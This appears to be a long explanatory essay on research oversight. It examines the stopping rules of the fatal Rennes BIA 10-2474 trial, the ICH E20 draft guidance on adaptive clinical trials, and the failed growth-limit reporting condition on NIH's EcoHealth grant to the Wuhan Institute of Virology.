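The Rennes protocol defined a severe event as one that kept a volunteer from daily activities, and a serious event as one that endangered life or independence or led to hospitalization. It set a threshold for severe events, at which a halt was compulsory, but none for serious ones. Even the severe threshold may never have been met. By the expert committee's account, three volunteers became gravely ill and two had mild symptoms, so a literal count could have stopped at three, one short of the threshold, even though one man in the group had died.

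A policy written as a function should return an action for every possible history. The Rennes plan returned none for "one volunteer in hospital on day five", because its decision points fell between groups and the emergency fell between two doses given to the same group. The next dose therefore went ahead at eight o'clock, as scheduled. A clause letting the companies halt for any safety reason did cover the case, but someone had to pause to use it.

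A rule can close such gaps without listing every emergency if its default is to stop. A reviewer could have asked for one sentence saying that if anything happened that the protocol didn't cover, dosing would stop until a named doctor decided it could resume.

How much harm that would have prevented is uncertain. The man who died had taken five doses, 250 mg in total, and the others took six. Since five doses were enough to kill one person, the others' injuries may already have been under way on Monday morning.

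### What the file contained in June 2015

Bial had tested the drug on mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. The experts converted the highest dose that left animals unharmed into a human dose and got 96 mg, close to the planned maximum of 100 mg. Very high doses had damaged the brains of three rodents and the brainstems of some monkeys, and researchers had put down several monkeys and two dogs early. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a review of this class of drugs, reports that animals showed unsteadiness and weakness even at doses below the toxic ones.

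The expert committee read the same file knowing where the harm had occurred, and it warned that this hindsight could mislead. Most animals show some damage at high enough doses, so after an accident reviewers can nearly always find a result that seems to have predicted it. The committee concluded that nothing in the animal data ruled out a trial in humans.

Another weakness visible on paper was that BIA 10-2474 began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that blocked FAAH. For a Pfizer drug of the same type, the ratio was about 14,000. Bial had also tested only three other enzymes from FAAH's family, which has around 300 members. A ratio of 50 to 100 looks ample as long as the dose stays near the amount needed to block FAAH.

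Animal data had suggested that a human dose of 10 to 40 mg would block the enzyme FAAH completely. In the volunteers, 0.25 mg blocked about half of it and 5 mg nearly all. A daily dose of 50 mg was thus ten times what was needed for the drug's intended effect, and the planned 100 mg was twenty times. Companies have a reason to exceed the effective dose, since they want to know the safety margin before patients take the drug. But above 5 mg, extra drug could block little more FAAH and was increasingly likely to bind to something else.

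The expert committee held that nobody could have foreseen this when the trial was approved, but that the companies should have revised the plan once they saw it. The companies chose each next dose based on side effects and blood levels, without considering how much of the enzyme was already blocked. Rules that use little of the history are easier to review, as the chemist's one-page plan was, but the Rennes plan left out the measurement that gave the strongest reason not to raise the dose.

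### If someone had signed separately for 50 mg

Suppose a reviewer had received a form for the 50 mg group in the first days of January. It would have contained a clean safety record from 84 people. It would also have contained a reassuring calculation. At 10 mg a day, the drug built up in the body to about 1.7 times the level after one dose. On that basis 50 mg a day should act like a single dose of

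$$50 \times 1.7 = 85 \text{ mg},$$

and six volunteers had tolerated 100 mg. d'Autume and Duhamel accept that in theory the choice exposed the volunteers no more than the earlier group. A reviewer who relied on it would probably have signed.

The calculation assumes that the drug builds up at 50 mg just as it does at 10 mg. There were reasons to doubt this. In the single-dose study, exposure rose faster than the dose somewhere between 40 and 100 mg, probably because the body's means of clearing the drug were saturated. The factor of 1.7 was itself odd. If the amount in the blood halves every $h$ hours, the textbook formula for a daily drug gives a build-up of

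$$\frac{1}{1 - 2^{-24/h}}.$$

The 100 mg group had a half-life of about ten hours, for which the formula gives an accumulation factor of 1.23. A factor of 1.7 would need a half-life of about 19 hours. The formula treats the body as a single well-mixed container, so a mismatch proves little, but it was a reason to wait for the 20 mg results. Those results later showed that exposure rose faster than the dose and that levels were still rising slowly after several days.

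The total dose also deserved attention. The 20 mg group had taken 200 mg over ten days, and the 50 mg group passed that total on its fifth day, when the first man fell ill. The expert committee attributed the harm to the accumulated dose, though with only one affected group, nobody can separate the effect of the total from the effect of how fast it built up.

A second approval would therefore have helped only if it came with the right conditions. The most useful one was to wait for the 20 mg measurements, which the protocol did not require. Another was to start one or two volunteers well ahead of the rest. The usual 24-hour gap would have revealed nothing, because the symptoms took five days to appear, like the late reactions that a 3+3 trial misses. The actual reviewers might not have set either condition, since they saw the 2.5-fold step from 20 to 50 mg in 2015 and raised no objection.

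ANSM's expert committee objected to the last dose increase. Earlier steps in the repeated-dose study had only doubled the dose, and the committee thought increases should get smaller towards the top of the dose range. It concluded that the steeper last step had probably contributed significantly to the accident.

### Compliance and its critics

*ANSM Committee Delves Into Nitty-Gritty of Fatal French Phase I Trial* (Brennan, 2016) reported that Biotrial maintained it had followed international regulations throughout. Biotrial also maintained that its name should not be the only one associated with the death. Bial argued that lower repeated doses were safe enough because volunteers had tolerated single 100 mg doses, and that the differences in blood levels between volunteers were ordinary.

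The inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel, found that the protocol broke no rule and matched common practice, but judged that it gave the companies so much latitude that volunteers were not properly protected. They held both companies responsible for an insufficiently cautious dose and for informing the agency late, and Biotrial also for giving the sixth dose and for failing to renew the volunteers' consent. Bernard Bégaud, who led the expert committee, told reporters that the companies seemed to have respected the rules but perhaps not common sense, according to Medical Xpress. The health minister, Marisol Touraine, said that the agency had complied with the regulations but that these now needed tightening, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Après Rennes, Marisol Touraine renforce la sécurité des volontaires aux essais* reported. She adopted all 19 of the inspectors' recommendations and gave Biotrial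 a month to produce an action plan or lose its permission to run such trials on the site, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*.

Regulators took nearly 18 months to determine the cause as far as they could. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* summarises the American and European agencies' conclusion that BIA 10-2474 had damaged something other than its target and that the danger was specific to this drug. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar injuries.

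### The European guideline of 2017

The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007, after an antibody called TGN1412 caused a violent immune reaction in volunteers in London. That version concentrated on the first dose. The death in Rennes, which occurred in the fifth group of the third study in a protocol, prompted a revision. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* records a British regulator's account of the revision, which came into force on 1 February 2018 and extends to protocols that combine several early studies and adapt as results come in.

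The revised guideline calls for a review of the accumulated data before a trial moves to the next group or the next study. It also calls for sentinels in later groups as well as the first, unless the sponsor can justify leaving them out, and for sponsors to consider target saturation when setting the maximum dose. It says dosing of healthy volunteers should stop after one serious reaction that is at least possibly due to the drug, or after severe reactions in two members of the same group. *Who is a 'healthy subject'?*, a consensus paper by specialists in early trials, also recommends that every protocol contain separate stopping rules for the trial, the group and the individual.

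With six people on the drug, each with a one-in-three chance of a serious reaction, a rule that halts dosing after the first such reaction takes effect 91% of the time. It would have prevented the sixth dose in Rennes, provided Biotrial's doctors thought the drug might have caused the reaction. The French reports disagree on whether they did. The inspectors found that Biotrial had acknowledged a possible link when the man went to hospital, while the expert committee inferred from the sixth dose that it had not. A limit based on saturation would not have depended on that judgement. The enzyme was almost fully blocked at 5 mg, so Bial would have had to justify 50 mg before any volunteer took it.

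## Adaptive drug trials: what regulators ask before they accept a rule

If a drug gets through early trials like the one in Rennes, its makers usually have to run much larger confirmatory trials to show that it works. Regulators rely on those results to decide whether doctors may prescribe it. Some confirmatory trials also follow a rule that changes them partway through. Reviewers of such a rule still care about patients' safety, but they also worry that the rule will make a useless drug look effective.

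The main international text on adaptive trials is FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. ICH endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025, and FDA issued it for comment that September. ICH's Assembly, which adopts final guidelines, scheduled a meeting for 17 and 18 November 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. There is no confirmation that E20 became final, so the 2025 draft is the version to use.

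### What counts as adaptive

An interim analysis is a planned look at the data while a trial is still running. ICH calls a trial adaptive if its protocol, written before the trial starts, allows planned changes based on interim analyses. ICH's draft guideline covers five kinds of change: stopping early, changing the number of patients, restricting the trial to a subgroup, dropping a treatment or dose, and changing patients' odds of getting each treatment.

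The definition of an adaptive design excludes amendments (changes to an already approved plan) proposed in response to surprising interim results. It also excludes changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. Companies can still make such changes, but they can't present them as part of an adaptive design.

Before the trial starts, the company has to specify:

- how many interim analyses there will be, and when
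- what may change, and the rule for changing it
- the statistical methods for the interim and final results
- who will see the interim results, and how everyone else will be kept from them

A trial that may grow also needs a minimum and maximum number of patients, and a trial that may drop a dose needs a plan for the patients already taking it.

ICH advises companies to limit the number and complexity of adaptations in a confirmatory trial. One of its reasons is that a single trial with many adaptations can replace a series of trials, without the pauses researchers would use to study one set of results before planning the next. ICH's example is a trial that starts with two doses and keeps the better one. This works well if an earlier trial compared a wider range of doses and left only these two in doubt. Without that earlier trial, both doses may be wrong, and the rule can only choose between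 them.

### What one extra look does to the false-positive rate

Suppose a company compares a useless drug with a placebo in 400 patients. By convention, it may claim a difference if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the company analyzes the data only once, at the end, it will wrongly claim a difference in 5% of such trials.

If its statisticians also analyze the results after 200 patients, and stop the trial if the difference already passes the same test, an ineffective drug has two chances to pass by luck. Because both analyses include the first 200 patients, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8.3%, rather than the 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% it would be if the analyses were independent. With five equally spaced analyses, it is about 14%.

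The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. The table compares four plans, assuming that a single final analysis of 400 patients would detect the hoped-for effect 90% of the time.

| Plan | False positives if the drug is useless | Effect detected if the drug works | Average number of patients if the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis at 400 patients, 5% test | 5% | 90% | 400 |
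| Looks at 200 and 400, 5% test each time | 8.3% | 91% | 274 |
| Looks at 200 and 400, 2.9% test each time | 5% | 87% | 291 |
| Looks at 200 and 400, 0.5% test and then 4.8% | 5% | 90% | 339 |

These figures, which statisticians call operating characteristics, describe how a rule performs over many hypothetical trials. A reviewer can have all of them before the first patient enrols. The last plan looks attractive because, if the drug works, it needs 61 fewer patients on average and is almost as likely to detect the effect.

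However, this plan has two drawbacks that the table doesn't show. About 31% of trials of the working drug stop at 200 patients, and those trials overstate the drug's effect by 50% on average, because a trial usually needs a lucky first half to pass such a strict test. Stopping early also leaves less evidence on side effects. If one patient in 200 has a particular bad reaction, a trial that gives the drug to 200 people has a 63% chance of including at least one case, compared with 39% for a trial that stops after 100 people have taken it. FDA's draft therefore recommends statistical methods that correct the estimate, and interim analyses late enough to provide adequate safety data.

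### Choosing the size after seeing the result

ICH warns that the false-positive rate can more than double in another kind of trial, where the company uses the interim effect to decide how many more patients to enrol, then analyses the data as if it had fixed the sample size in advance. The worst-case rate can be calculated.

Let $z$ be the difference between drug and placebo, divided by the amount that luck typically moves it. The company claims that the drug works if $z$ is above 1.96 at the end of the trial, which happens 2.5% of the time with a useless drug. (The other half of the 5% in the table is trials where the placebo looks better.) Suppose the company wants to make the claim whether or not it is true, and can pick any trial size after seeing the interim value, $z_1$.

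If $z_1$ is already above 1.96, the company stops and makes its claim. If $z_1$ is negative, it enrols so many more patients that the bad start hardly counts, which gives it a fresh chance of nearly 2.5%. In between, its best choice is a total of $(1.96/z_1)^2$ times the number of patients so far. With $z_1 = 1$ after 200 patients, that means a trial of 768. Averaged over every possible interim result, the chance of a false claim is

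$$0.025 + \tfrac{1}{4}\,e^{-1.96^2/2} \approx 0.025 + 0.037 = 6.2\%,$$

or two and a half times the intended rate. Few real companies would behave like this, and a maximum size, which ICH requires them to state in advance, lowers the figure. But an honest company that follows a similar rule for good reasons gets some of the same inflation.

### Why the rule is only "anticipated"

Reviewers could solve this problem by holding the company to one exact rule and calculating the right threshold for that rule. ICH generally recommends instead that the company analyse the data with a method that stays valid whatever rule is used to choose the sample size. The company still has to write its rule down, but the people who apply it may depart from it, which is why the draft calls the rule "anticipated".

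One such method gives the two stages fixed weights before the trial. Let $Z_1$ be the test result from patients before the interim analysis, and $Z_2$ the result from later patients alone. The final test uses

$$Z = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}\,Z_1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}}\,Z_2.$$

If the drug does nothing, $Z_2$ has the same distribution whether the second stage has 200 patients or 2,000, so $Z$ exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of trials under any rule for choosing that size. The method does waste some data. If the company makes the second stage three times as large as the first, each later patient counts only 58% as much as an earlier one.

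The guarantee holds for every policy within the design, much as the bound based on the worst permitted experiment does in a laboratory campaign. A reviewer can therefore limit false positives without predicting what the people running the trial will do. She still needs the anticipated rule to estimate the trial's likely size and its chance of detecting a real effect, since both depend on their decisions.

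ICH wants to allow departures because a rule written in advance can leave out something important. In its example, the rule is to keep the more effective of two doses, since nobody expects a serious safety problem. The interim data then suggest that the doses work about equally well but that the higher one has an unexpected side effect. ICH's approach is that the committee may depart from the rule and choose the lower dose, and that the protocol should state beforehand that departures are possible and what might justify them. The limit on false positives holds even if the committee judges poorly, unlike the volunteers' protection in Rennes.

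The same reasoning applies to stopping for futility, which means ending a trial that is unlikely to succeed. A company could promise to stop whenever the interim result falls below a set threshold. Its statisticians could then relax the final test slightly, because some useless drugs that would have passed by luck would be dropped early. If the committee later continued a trial despite the promise, the relaxed test would let too many useless drugs through. ICH recommends keeping the final test strict and treating the futility threshold as guidance.

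This freedom is harder to allow in some trials, such as cancer trials that measure survival. Many patients who enrolled before the interim analysis are still alive at that point, and their deaths will count in the second stage. If the committee can see that their tumours are shrinking, it already knows something about the second stage when it decides how long that stage should be. The two stages are then no longer independent, and even the weighted test can produce too many false positives. ICH gives companies several solutions, such as using a fixed rule based only on survival, followed without exception, or defining the stages by when patients enrolled. When validity depends on following the rule exactly, the protocol has to make that clear.

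### Simulating the trial before it starts

Statisticians can calculate operating characteristics directly for a trial with one interim analysis, but they usually have to simulate them for a trial that may drop a dose, change its size and then stop early. The FDA's draft describes the process in some detail.

The statisticians first choose scenarios, which are combinations of assumptions. In one, the drug does nothing, 30% of patients recover anyway and 10% drop out. In another, it helps a little and more patients drop out. For each scenario, the computer runs many simulated trials, applying the interim rule and the final analysis to each. The share of simulated trials that succeed when the drug does nothing is the estimated false-positive rate. The same runs give the trial's average size and duration, and how far the estimated effect tends to be from the true one. ICH also wants companies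 to simulate simpler designs, such as a trial with no adaptation, under the same scenarios for comparison.

ICH suggests that 100,000 or more simulated trials per scenario may be important for estimating false-positive rates, because smaller numbers leave too much sampling error. If the true rate is 2.5%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated trials will typically fall between 1.5% and 3.5%, so a reviewer could not tell a sound design from a faulty one. With 100,000, the range narrows to between 2.4% and 2.6%. Fewer simulations may be enough to estimate the chance of detecting a real effect, where an error of a percentage point matters less.

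The company then submits a report with the assumptions, the reasons for them, any custom code and the starting seed, so that regulators can rerun the simulation. ICH also asks for a few individual simulated trials, with different interim decisions and both good and bad outcomes. Averages can hide odd behaviour, like the jump to a dose twelve times higher in the leukaemia trial that used the continual reassessment method. The individual trials give the reviewer a chance to notice such behaviour, although she sees only the ones the company picks.

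ICH acknowledges that even in the simplest designs nobody can simulate every set of conditions under which a drug has no benefit. The recovery rate without the drug might be 30%, 31% or any other value, might vary between hospitals, and might change during the trial. When companies rely on simulation to show that false positives are under control, ICH therefore also expects them to justify their choice of scenarios. They have to argue that the scenarios cover the plausible range and are close enough together that the false positive rate stays under control between them.

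A made-up trial shows how a missing scenario can matter. Its rule gives more patients the treatment that seems to be doing better. The first 100 patients are split evenly between a useless drug and the usual treatment, and the drug happens to look good, so 80 of the next 100 get it. Meanwhile, general care improves, and the recovery rate for everyone rises from 40% to 60%. The drug group now has 50 early and 80 late patients, and its expected recovery rate is

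$$\frac{50 \times 0.4 + 80 \times 0.6}{130} \approx 52\%.$$

The other group has 50 early and 20 late patients, and the same calculation gives 46%. The useless drug appears six or seven points better because more of its patients enrolled late. If the statisticians simulated only a constant recovery rate, none of their 100,000 simulated trials would show this bias. ICH warns about such time trends in the draft. One solution is to change the odds only once or a few times and to compare patients within each stage, where the two groups' recovery rates are equal in this example.

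Regulators have not fully agreed on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with prior beliefs or with data from earlier studies. A footnote in the draft calls its section on them "not fully harmonized", and EMA's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* invites further examples of their use. Borrowing from earlier studies can make a trial smaller, but if those studies involved different patients, the borrowed data can make an ineffective drug appear to work. ICH wants simulations in which the earlier and new data conflict. It also wants to know in advance how much the company will borrow and how much conflict will make it stop borrowing.

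### A second reviewer who sees the results

Regulators approve the rule without seeing any of the results it will act on. An independent data monitoring committee sees those results as they come in. Many large trials already have such a committee to protect patients, and in an adaptive trial it can also take on the interim decisions. ICH recommends that its members have no role in the trial, no conflicts of interest and no ties to the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial). At least one member should be a statistician with experience of interim monitoring. A separate group of statisticians prepares the committee's reports, so that nobody who runs the trial needs to handle results by treatment group.

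The committee studies the results and sends a recommendation, such as "continue" or "drop the higher dose", to designated people at the company who are separate from the trial team. The company should generally be able to act on it without seeing the results. If the committee recommends stopping early, the company may receive the key results, because the company decides whether to end the trial.

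One reason to keep the committee separate from the sponsor is that the sponsor has an incentive to resize the trial until it succeeds. The weighted test removes that danger, but not the danger that people will behave differently once they know the results. Doctors who hear that the drug seems to be failing may enrol fewer patients or different ones, and patients may stop taking it. ICH describes such effects as difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for. It recommends keeping group results secret even when doctors and patients know who is getting which treatment.

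Even the rule can reveal interim results. If a protocol contains a formula that turns the interim effect into a new trial size, anyone who knows the formula and hears that the trial will now enrol 620 patients can work out the effect. ICH suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each could result from a wide range of interim effects. It also suggests moving the details of the rule from the protocol to a confidential document, and telling hospitals only that the trial has not yet reached its target.

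Regulators receive the full rule before the trial begins, but reviewers who read only the protocol may not see the most important part. The draft has no provision on whether ethics committees should see the confidential document.

The monitoring committee, like the safety committee in a dose-finding trial, works within a rule that others have approved but sees actual results before each major step. ICH wants the company to go through the rule with the committee before the trial starts, because any disagreement that first comes up at an interim meeting has to be resolved while patients are still enrolling. After the trial, the company has to give regulators the committee's minutes, an explanation of any departure from the plan and a comparison of patients who enrolled before and after the interim analysis. A large difference between the two groups may be the only visible sign that results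 leaked.

The committee meets at intervals and reads data that others have collected, checked and cleaned, so its information is out of date. In an emergency between meetings, patients still depend on their own doctors and the trial's ordinary safety reporting.

### What an ethics committee votes on

Ethics committees have a harder task when a trial has no fixed list of treatments. In a platform trial, several drugs can share one control group, and drugs can be added or dropped over the years. Suppose such a trial begins with drugs A and B. A year later the monitoring committee drops A because it isn't working, and six months after that the organisers want to add drug C, which has just done well in a small study elsewhere.

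Dropping A fits ICH's definition of an adaptation if the protocol included a rule for it. Adding C does not, because the reason for adding it came from outside the trial. So arms in the same trial close under a rule approved at the start but open by amendment.

Neither a single vote nor a series of amendments deals with this well. A committee that votes only at the start can't weigh the side effects of a drug that nobody has proposed yet. If it votes on each amendment, it sees C's safety record, but each amendment looks like a small change to a trial it has already accepted, just as each of 200 laboratory forms shows only a 0.1% risk. Nobody has to ask whether patients in the control group should still get the old treatment after B has proved better, or how much of a burden the whole trial now puts on its patients.

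A committee could combine the two approaches by approving, at the start, the conditions that any new drug must meet, such as a completed dose-finding study and a maximum number of arms open at once. It would then vote on each new drug based on that drug's evidence, and review the full trial at fixed intervals to catch anything it had missed in the separate votes. This would take more of the committee's time than either approach alone, and might be too slow for a platform trial set up during an epidemic.

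Adding an arm also creates a risk of bias that a committee could easily overlook. If recovery rates rise from 40% to 60% during the trial, as in the example above, a useless drug added late will appear to raise the recovery rate by 20 points when compared with early control patients. Comparing its patients only with control patients who enrolled during the same period avoids this error but leaves a smaller control group.

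Patients who join an adaptive trial also approve something like a rule. FDA's draft says the consent form should cover the possibility that the trial will change, and that patients should understand why it might and that their rights and safety remain protected. But organisers can't tell them everything the rule does. If the odds of getting the drug have moved to 80%, a patient who hears that figure can guess which treatment is ahead, and so can her doctor. ICH wants organisers to limit what people can infer while maintaining ethical standards, such as adequate consent forms. This leaves ethics committees to decide how much a patient must know for her consent to be meaningful. The volunteers in Rennes were promised in writing that they would be told significant news, and they weren't. Organisers who withhold an adaptive trial's interim results need to explain this to patients beforehand,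 and should make clear that they can leave at any time.

### Who has to justify what

Drug companies and industry groups told the European Medicines Agency (EMA) that justifying an adaptive design under the draft ICH guideline seems to take more effort than justifying an ordinary one (Eglovitch 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). They praised the guideline overall. ACRO, an association of research companies that run trials for drug makers, told EMA that the lack of an international standard had hindered innovative trials and that the draft provides clarity.

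Proposing an adaptive trial does take more effort than proposing an ordinary one. ICH wants a "clear and compelling justification" for an adaptive design, including a comparison with non-adaptive designs. A company that proposes an ordinary trial doesn't have to show that an adaptive one would have been worse. But ordinary trials also rest on guesses, because their planners have to choose a size before they know how much patients' results will vary, and they can't correct it later. If they underestimate the variation, hundreds of patients may take part in a trial that is unlikely to give an answer.

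ICH asks for the extra work because adaptation can raise the false-positive rate, bias the estimated effect, leave less evidence on safety and let interim results leak. These reasons are much stronger for some designs than for others. ICH considers that a single well-planned opportunity to stop early, with an independent committee, may add minimal uncertainty, whereas changing several features of a trial may add a lot. For the first kind, a four-row table answers most of the questions, and a long justification would be wasted effort. For the second, reviewers depend on simulations whose scenarios the company chose, so it makes sense for the company to explain its choices.

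The standard is looser for exploratory trials, which come earlier and help companies choose doses and patients. ICH accepts that their protocols may describe general principles for adaptation instead of a specific rule, and that the company's own staff may take part in interim decisions. It gives dose escalation as an example. The argument for this leniency is that later trials will usually check the findings. A confirmatory trial can correct a mistaken belief that a drug is effective, but it can't undo an injury to a participant in an exploratory trial, such as the repeated-dose study in Rennes.

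## The Wuhan coronavirus grant: a growth limit that was meant to stop the work

Unlike the monitoring committee of a large drug trial, a funder of laboratory research usually hears about results only from the people it pays. A trigger set by the funder therefore works only if those people report the result that sets it off. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relied on such a trigger when it funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. This case concerns oversight, not the origin of Covid-19. NIH (2021) told Congress that the viruses studied under the grant were too genetically distant from the virus that causes Covid-19 to have become it.

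In May 2014, NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, awarded a five-year grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies diseases passing from animals to people. EcoHealth passed part of the money on to Wuhan.

### How the condition changed

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for projects that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading between mammals through the airways. In May 2016 NIAID read EcoHealth's annual report and asked whether its plans to study hybrids of related coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were highly unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop if one of them grew too well. In July NIAID decided that the pause didn't apply, and made the offer a condition of the grant.

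The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, later collected the wording in its *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), the source for the table. One log is a factor of ten.

| Date | Document | Result that sets off the trigger | What EcoHealth had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2016 | EcoHealth's offer | Growth above set benchmarks, or better growth in human airway cells | Stop immediately, inform NIAID, help decide what to do next |
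| 7 July 2016 | NIAID's letter | Growth "greater than 1 log over the parental backbone strain" | Stop all experiments with these viruses and hand over the data |
| 30 November 2016 | Revised award notice, year 3 | The same | The same |
| 26 May 2017 | Award notice, year 4 | None: NIAID left the condition out by mistake | Nothing stated |
| 18 June 2018 | Award notice, year 5 | Growth "by more than 1 log compared to wild type strains" | Notify NIAID immediately; further research "may require review" by HHS |
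| 24 July 2019 | Renewal for five more years | None: NIAID judged that the new work didn't need it | Nothing stated |

NIAID kept only one of the two triggers EcoHealth had offered. The one it dropped, better growth in human airway cells, was arguably closer to what the 2014 pause was about. By 2018 the condition required EcoHealth to report excess growth rather than stop work, and it compared growth with "wild type strains" instead of the parent virus, which may or may not mean the same thing. HHS holds that the condition applied from year 3 to the end of year 5, but the 2017 notice left it out, so a scientist who checked the current notice in year 4 would not have found a limit.

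### Why NIAID approved a project

NIAID couldn't have ruled out the dangerous experiments in advance, because the researchers were measuring how well each hybrid virus grew to find out which viruses were dangerous. The 2014 pause covered only outcomes that somebody could reasonably anticipate, so it didn't cover unexpected results. A trigger can cover them, but only if somebody has guessed which measurement will show them.

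NIH gave out more than $30.8 billion for outside research in the 2020 fiscal year, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). It leaves daily management to the organisations it funds and has no direct relationship with the laboratories those organisations pay. NIH staff monitor a grant mostly by reading reports and exchanging letters.

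NIH staff reviewed the research plan before funding it and concluded that it needed no special review, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. NIH added the condition as a precaution in case that judgement was wrong, and called it "an additional layer of oversight".

### One result, or two

In the experiment at issue, mice infected with one of the hybrids became sicker than mice infected with its parent, a result NIH described as unexpected. A figure in EcoHealth's year 5 report also appeared to show that the hybrid produced more than ten times as much virus as the parent.

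That report covered the year to 31 May 2019 and was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August 2021, eleven days after NIH wrote to ask for it. On 20 October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report the finding "right away", as the grant required, and gave EcoHealth five days to hand over all its unpublished data.

EcoHealth answered that it had already reported the finding, because the figure came from the same experiment as one in its year 4 report, which it had emailed to NIH on 25 April 2018 and discussed with NIH staff by phone that July. NIH had raised no concern then. EcoHealth also disputed that the virus had shown "enhanced growth". The figure counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which include dead and incomplete virus, whereas virologists normally mean infectious virus when they speak of growth. The difference appeared only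 early in the experiment, which used few mice.

NIH's experts compared the two reports and thought they more likely than not described different experiments. To check, NIH asked EcoHealth in November 2021 for Wuhan's original laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth didn't have them, so it forwarded the request, but it heard nothing back. A second request in January 2022 also failed. NIH (2022) ended Wuhan's share of the grant that August for breaches that no further conditions could remedy.

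In a January 2023 audit that did not judge the science, the inspector general agreed with NIH that a line in an annual report is not immediate notification. But the inspector general also criticised NIH for never defining the term and for not following up on the missing report for nearly two years.

In May 2024 HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding for reasons given in HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024), and six days later it suspended EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak (HHS 2024). On 17 January 2025 HHS barred both for five years, as the House Oversight Committee announced in *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak After COVID Select Reveals* (2025). The committee's Republican majority had campaigned for the decision, but Democratic staff on its coronavirus subcommittee also criticized EcoHealth. They concluded that it had not caused the pandemic, but found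 that it hadn't adequately monitored virus growth in Wuhan and that the figures in both reports arguably exceeded the limit.

If they are right about the figures, EcoHealth's main defence is weaker than it looks. Showing that the two experiments were one would move the breach back to 2018 and mean that NIH had the result on file for more than three years.

### What counted as growth

The condition set a tenfold limit but didn't define growth, or specify when in an experiment to measure it or how to treat noisy data. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a laboratory compares a hybrid with its parent at four times, and that each comparison has a typical error of 0.3 log. The hybrid truly grows 0.8 log better, or about six times, which is within the limit. If any single reading above 1 log (tenfold) counts, the hybrid triggers the limit 69% of the time. If only the average of the four readings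 counts, it does so 9% of the time. A hybrid that truly grows sixteen times better triggers the limit 99.6% of the time under the first rule and 91% under the second. If only the last reading counts, a difference that appears early and then fades, as EcoHealth describes, never triggers the limit.

The sensitive version is better for a trigger that leads to a phone call, because a false alarm does little harm, but scientists will reasonably want the stricter version for a trigger that ends a line of research. A reviewer can do this calculation before she signs only if the condition specifies the measurement.

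EcoHealth's reading, that only infectious virus counts as growth, creates a worse problem. It told the auditors that nobody had measured infectious virus in either year's experiments, so on that reading no result could have set off the trigger, however dangerous the hybrid. Unless the genetic count was good enough for the condition, the laboratory had no way to check whether it had exceeded the limit. A reviewer could have prevented this by requiring the measurement as well as the limit.

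The limit also covered only growth. NIH's letter to Congress emphasized how sick the mice became, but the condition didn't mention sickness. A hybrid that killed more mice but grew only five times better than its parent would have stayed within the limit.

### Who held the data

Scientists in Wuhan made the measurements, EcoHealth summarised them, and NIAID read the summary. At each step someone could overlook the result or explain it away, and the scientists and EcoHealth stood to lose time and funding if growth exceeded the limit. That doesn't mean either of them hid anything. A researcher who believes a reading is a passing artefact will see no reason to report it, and she may be right, but the condition was meant to have someone else make that judgement.

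EcoHealth's staff met Wuhan's scientists in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, and were in frequent contact by phone and email, yet EcoHealth held no copies of the notebooks. The inspector general found that its contracts allowed it to examine a partner's records, while NIH found that the Wuhan contract lacked the required clause on access. Either way, EcoHealth would have had to obtain the notebooks while the two sides were still on good terms. NIH asked for them 18 months after ordering EcoHealth to stop paying Wuhan. EcoHealth argued that political tension had by then cut off communication between the scientists. That is plausible, although congressional investigators found that Daszak had only passed on NIH's letter and had never asked for the notebooks himself.

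A funder that may need original records to check whether a trigger was met should therefore collect them during the work. After a dispute starts, whoever holds the records has the least reason to share them, and the funder may have no funding left to withhold.

### How fast, and who was looking

EcoHealth believed that its annual reports met the duty to notify. It told the auditors that the award notice did not contain the phrase "immediately notify". The November 2016 text sets no deadline, but the June 2018 notice requires EcoHealth to notify NIAID "immediately", without giving a number of days.

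The difference between the two readings is large. A result from the first day of year 5, 1 June 2018, would have reached NIAID 16 months later, at the end of September 2019, if the report had been submitted on time. The report was late, so NIH received even the year's last results after 26 months. The inspector general recommended that NIH define the process and the timeline, and NIH agreed to do so within 90 days of the audit's publication.

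Under NIH's own rules, its staff should have followed up on the overdue report within 30 days of the deadline. EcoHealth said that the online system had locked it out after NIH renewed the grant, that NIH hadn't returned its calls, and that it took NIH's silence to mean nothing was wrong. NIH's login records show no lockout, and they show that EcoHealth used the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. Daszak gave a simpler explanation in an October 2021 email, writing that EcoHealth had assumed it didn't need to file the report once the grant had new funding.

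The weakness of the arrangement was that when NIAID heard nothing, it could not tell whether every virus had stayed under the limit, whether one had crossed it, or whether nobody had checked. A stronger condition would have required EcoHealth to send a short statement at fixed intervals with the highest growth measured so far, even if it was unremarkable. A missing statement would then have been a warning. NIAID instead used the same kind of trigger again in June 2020, on a new grant to EcoHealth for virus research in Southeast Asia. This one did require EcoHealth to stop all experiments and notify NIAID if certain outcomes occurred. By then, the report that would have shown how the first trigger had worked was almost nine months overdue.

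### What separate approvals would have changed

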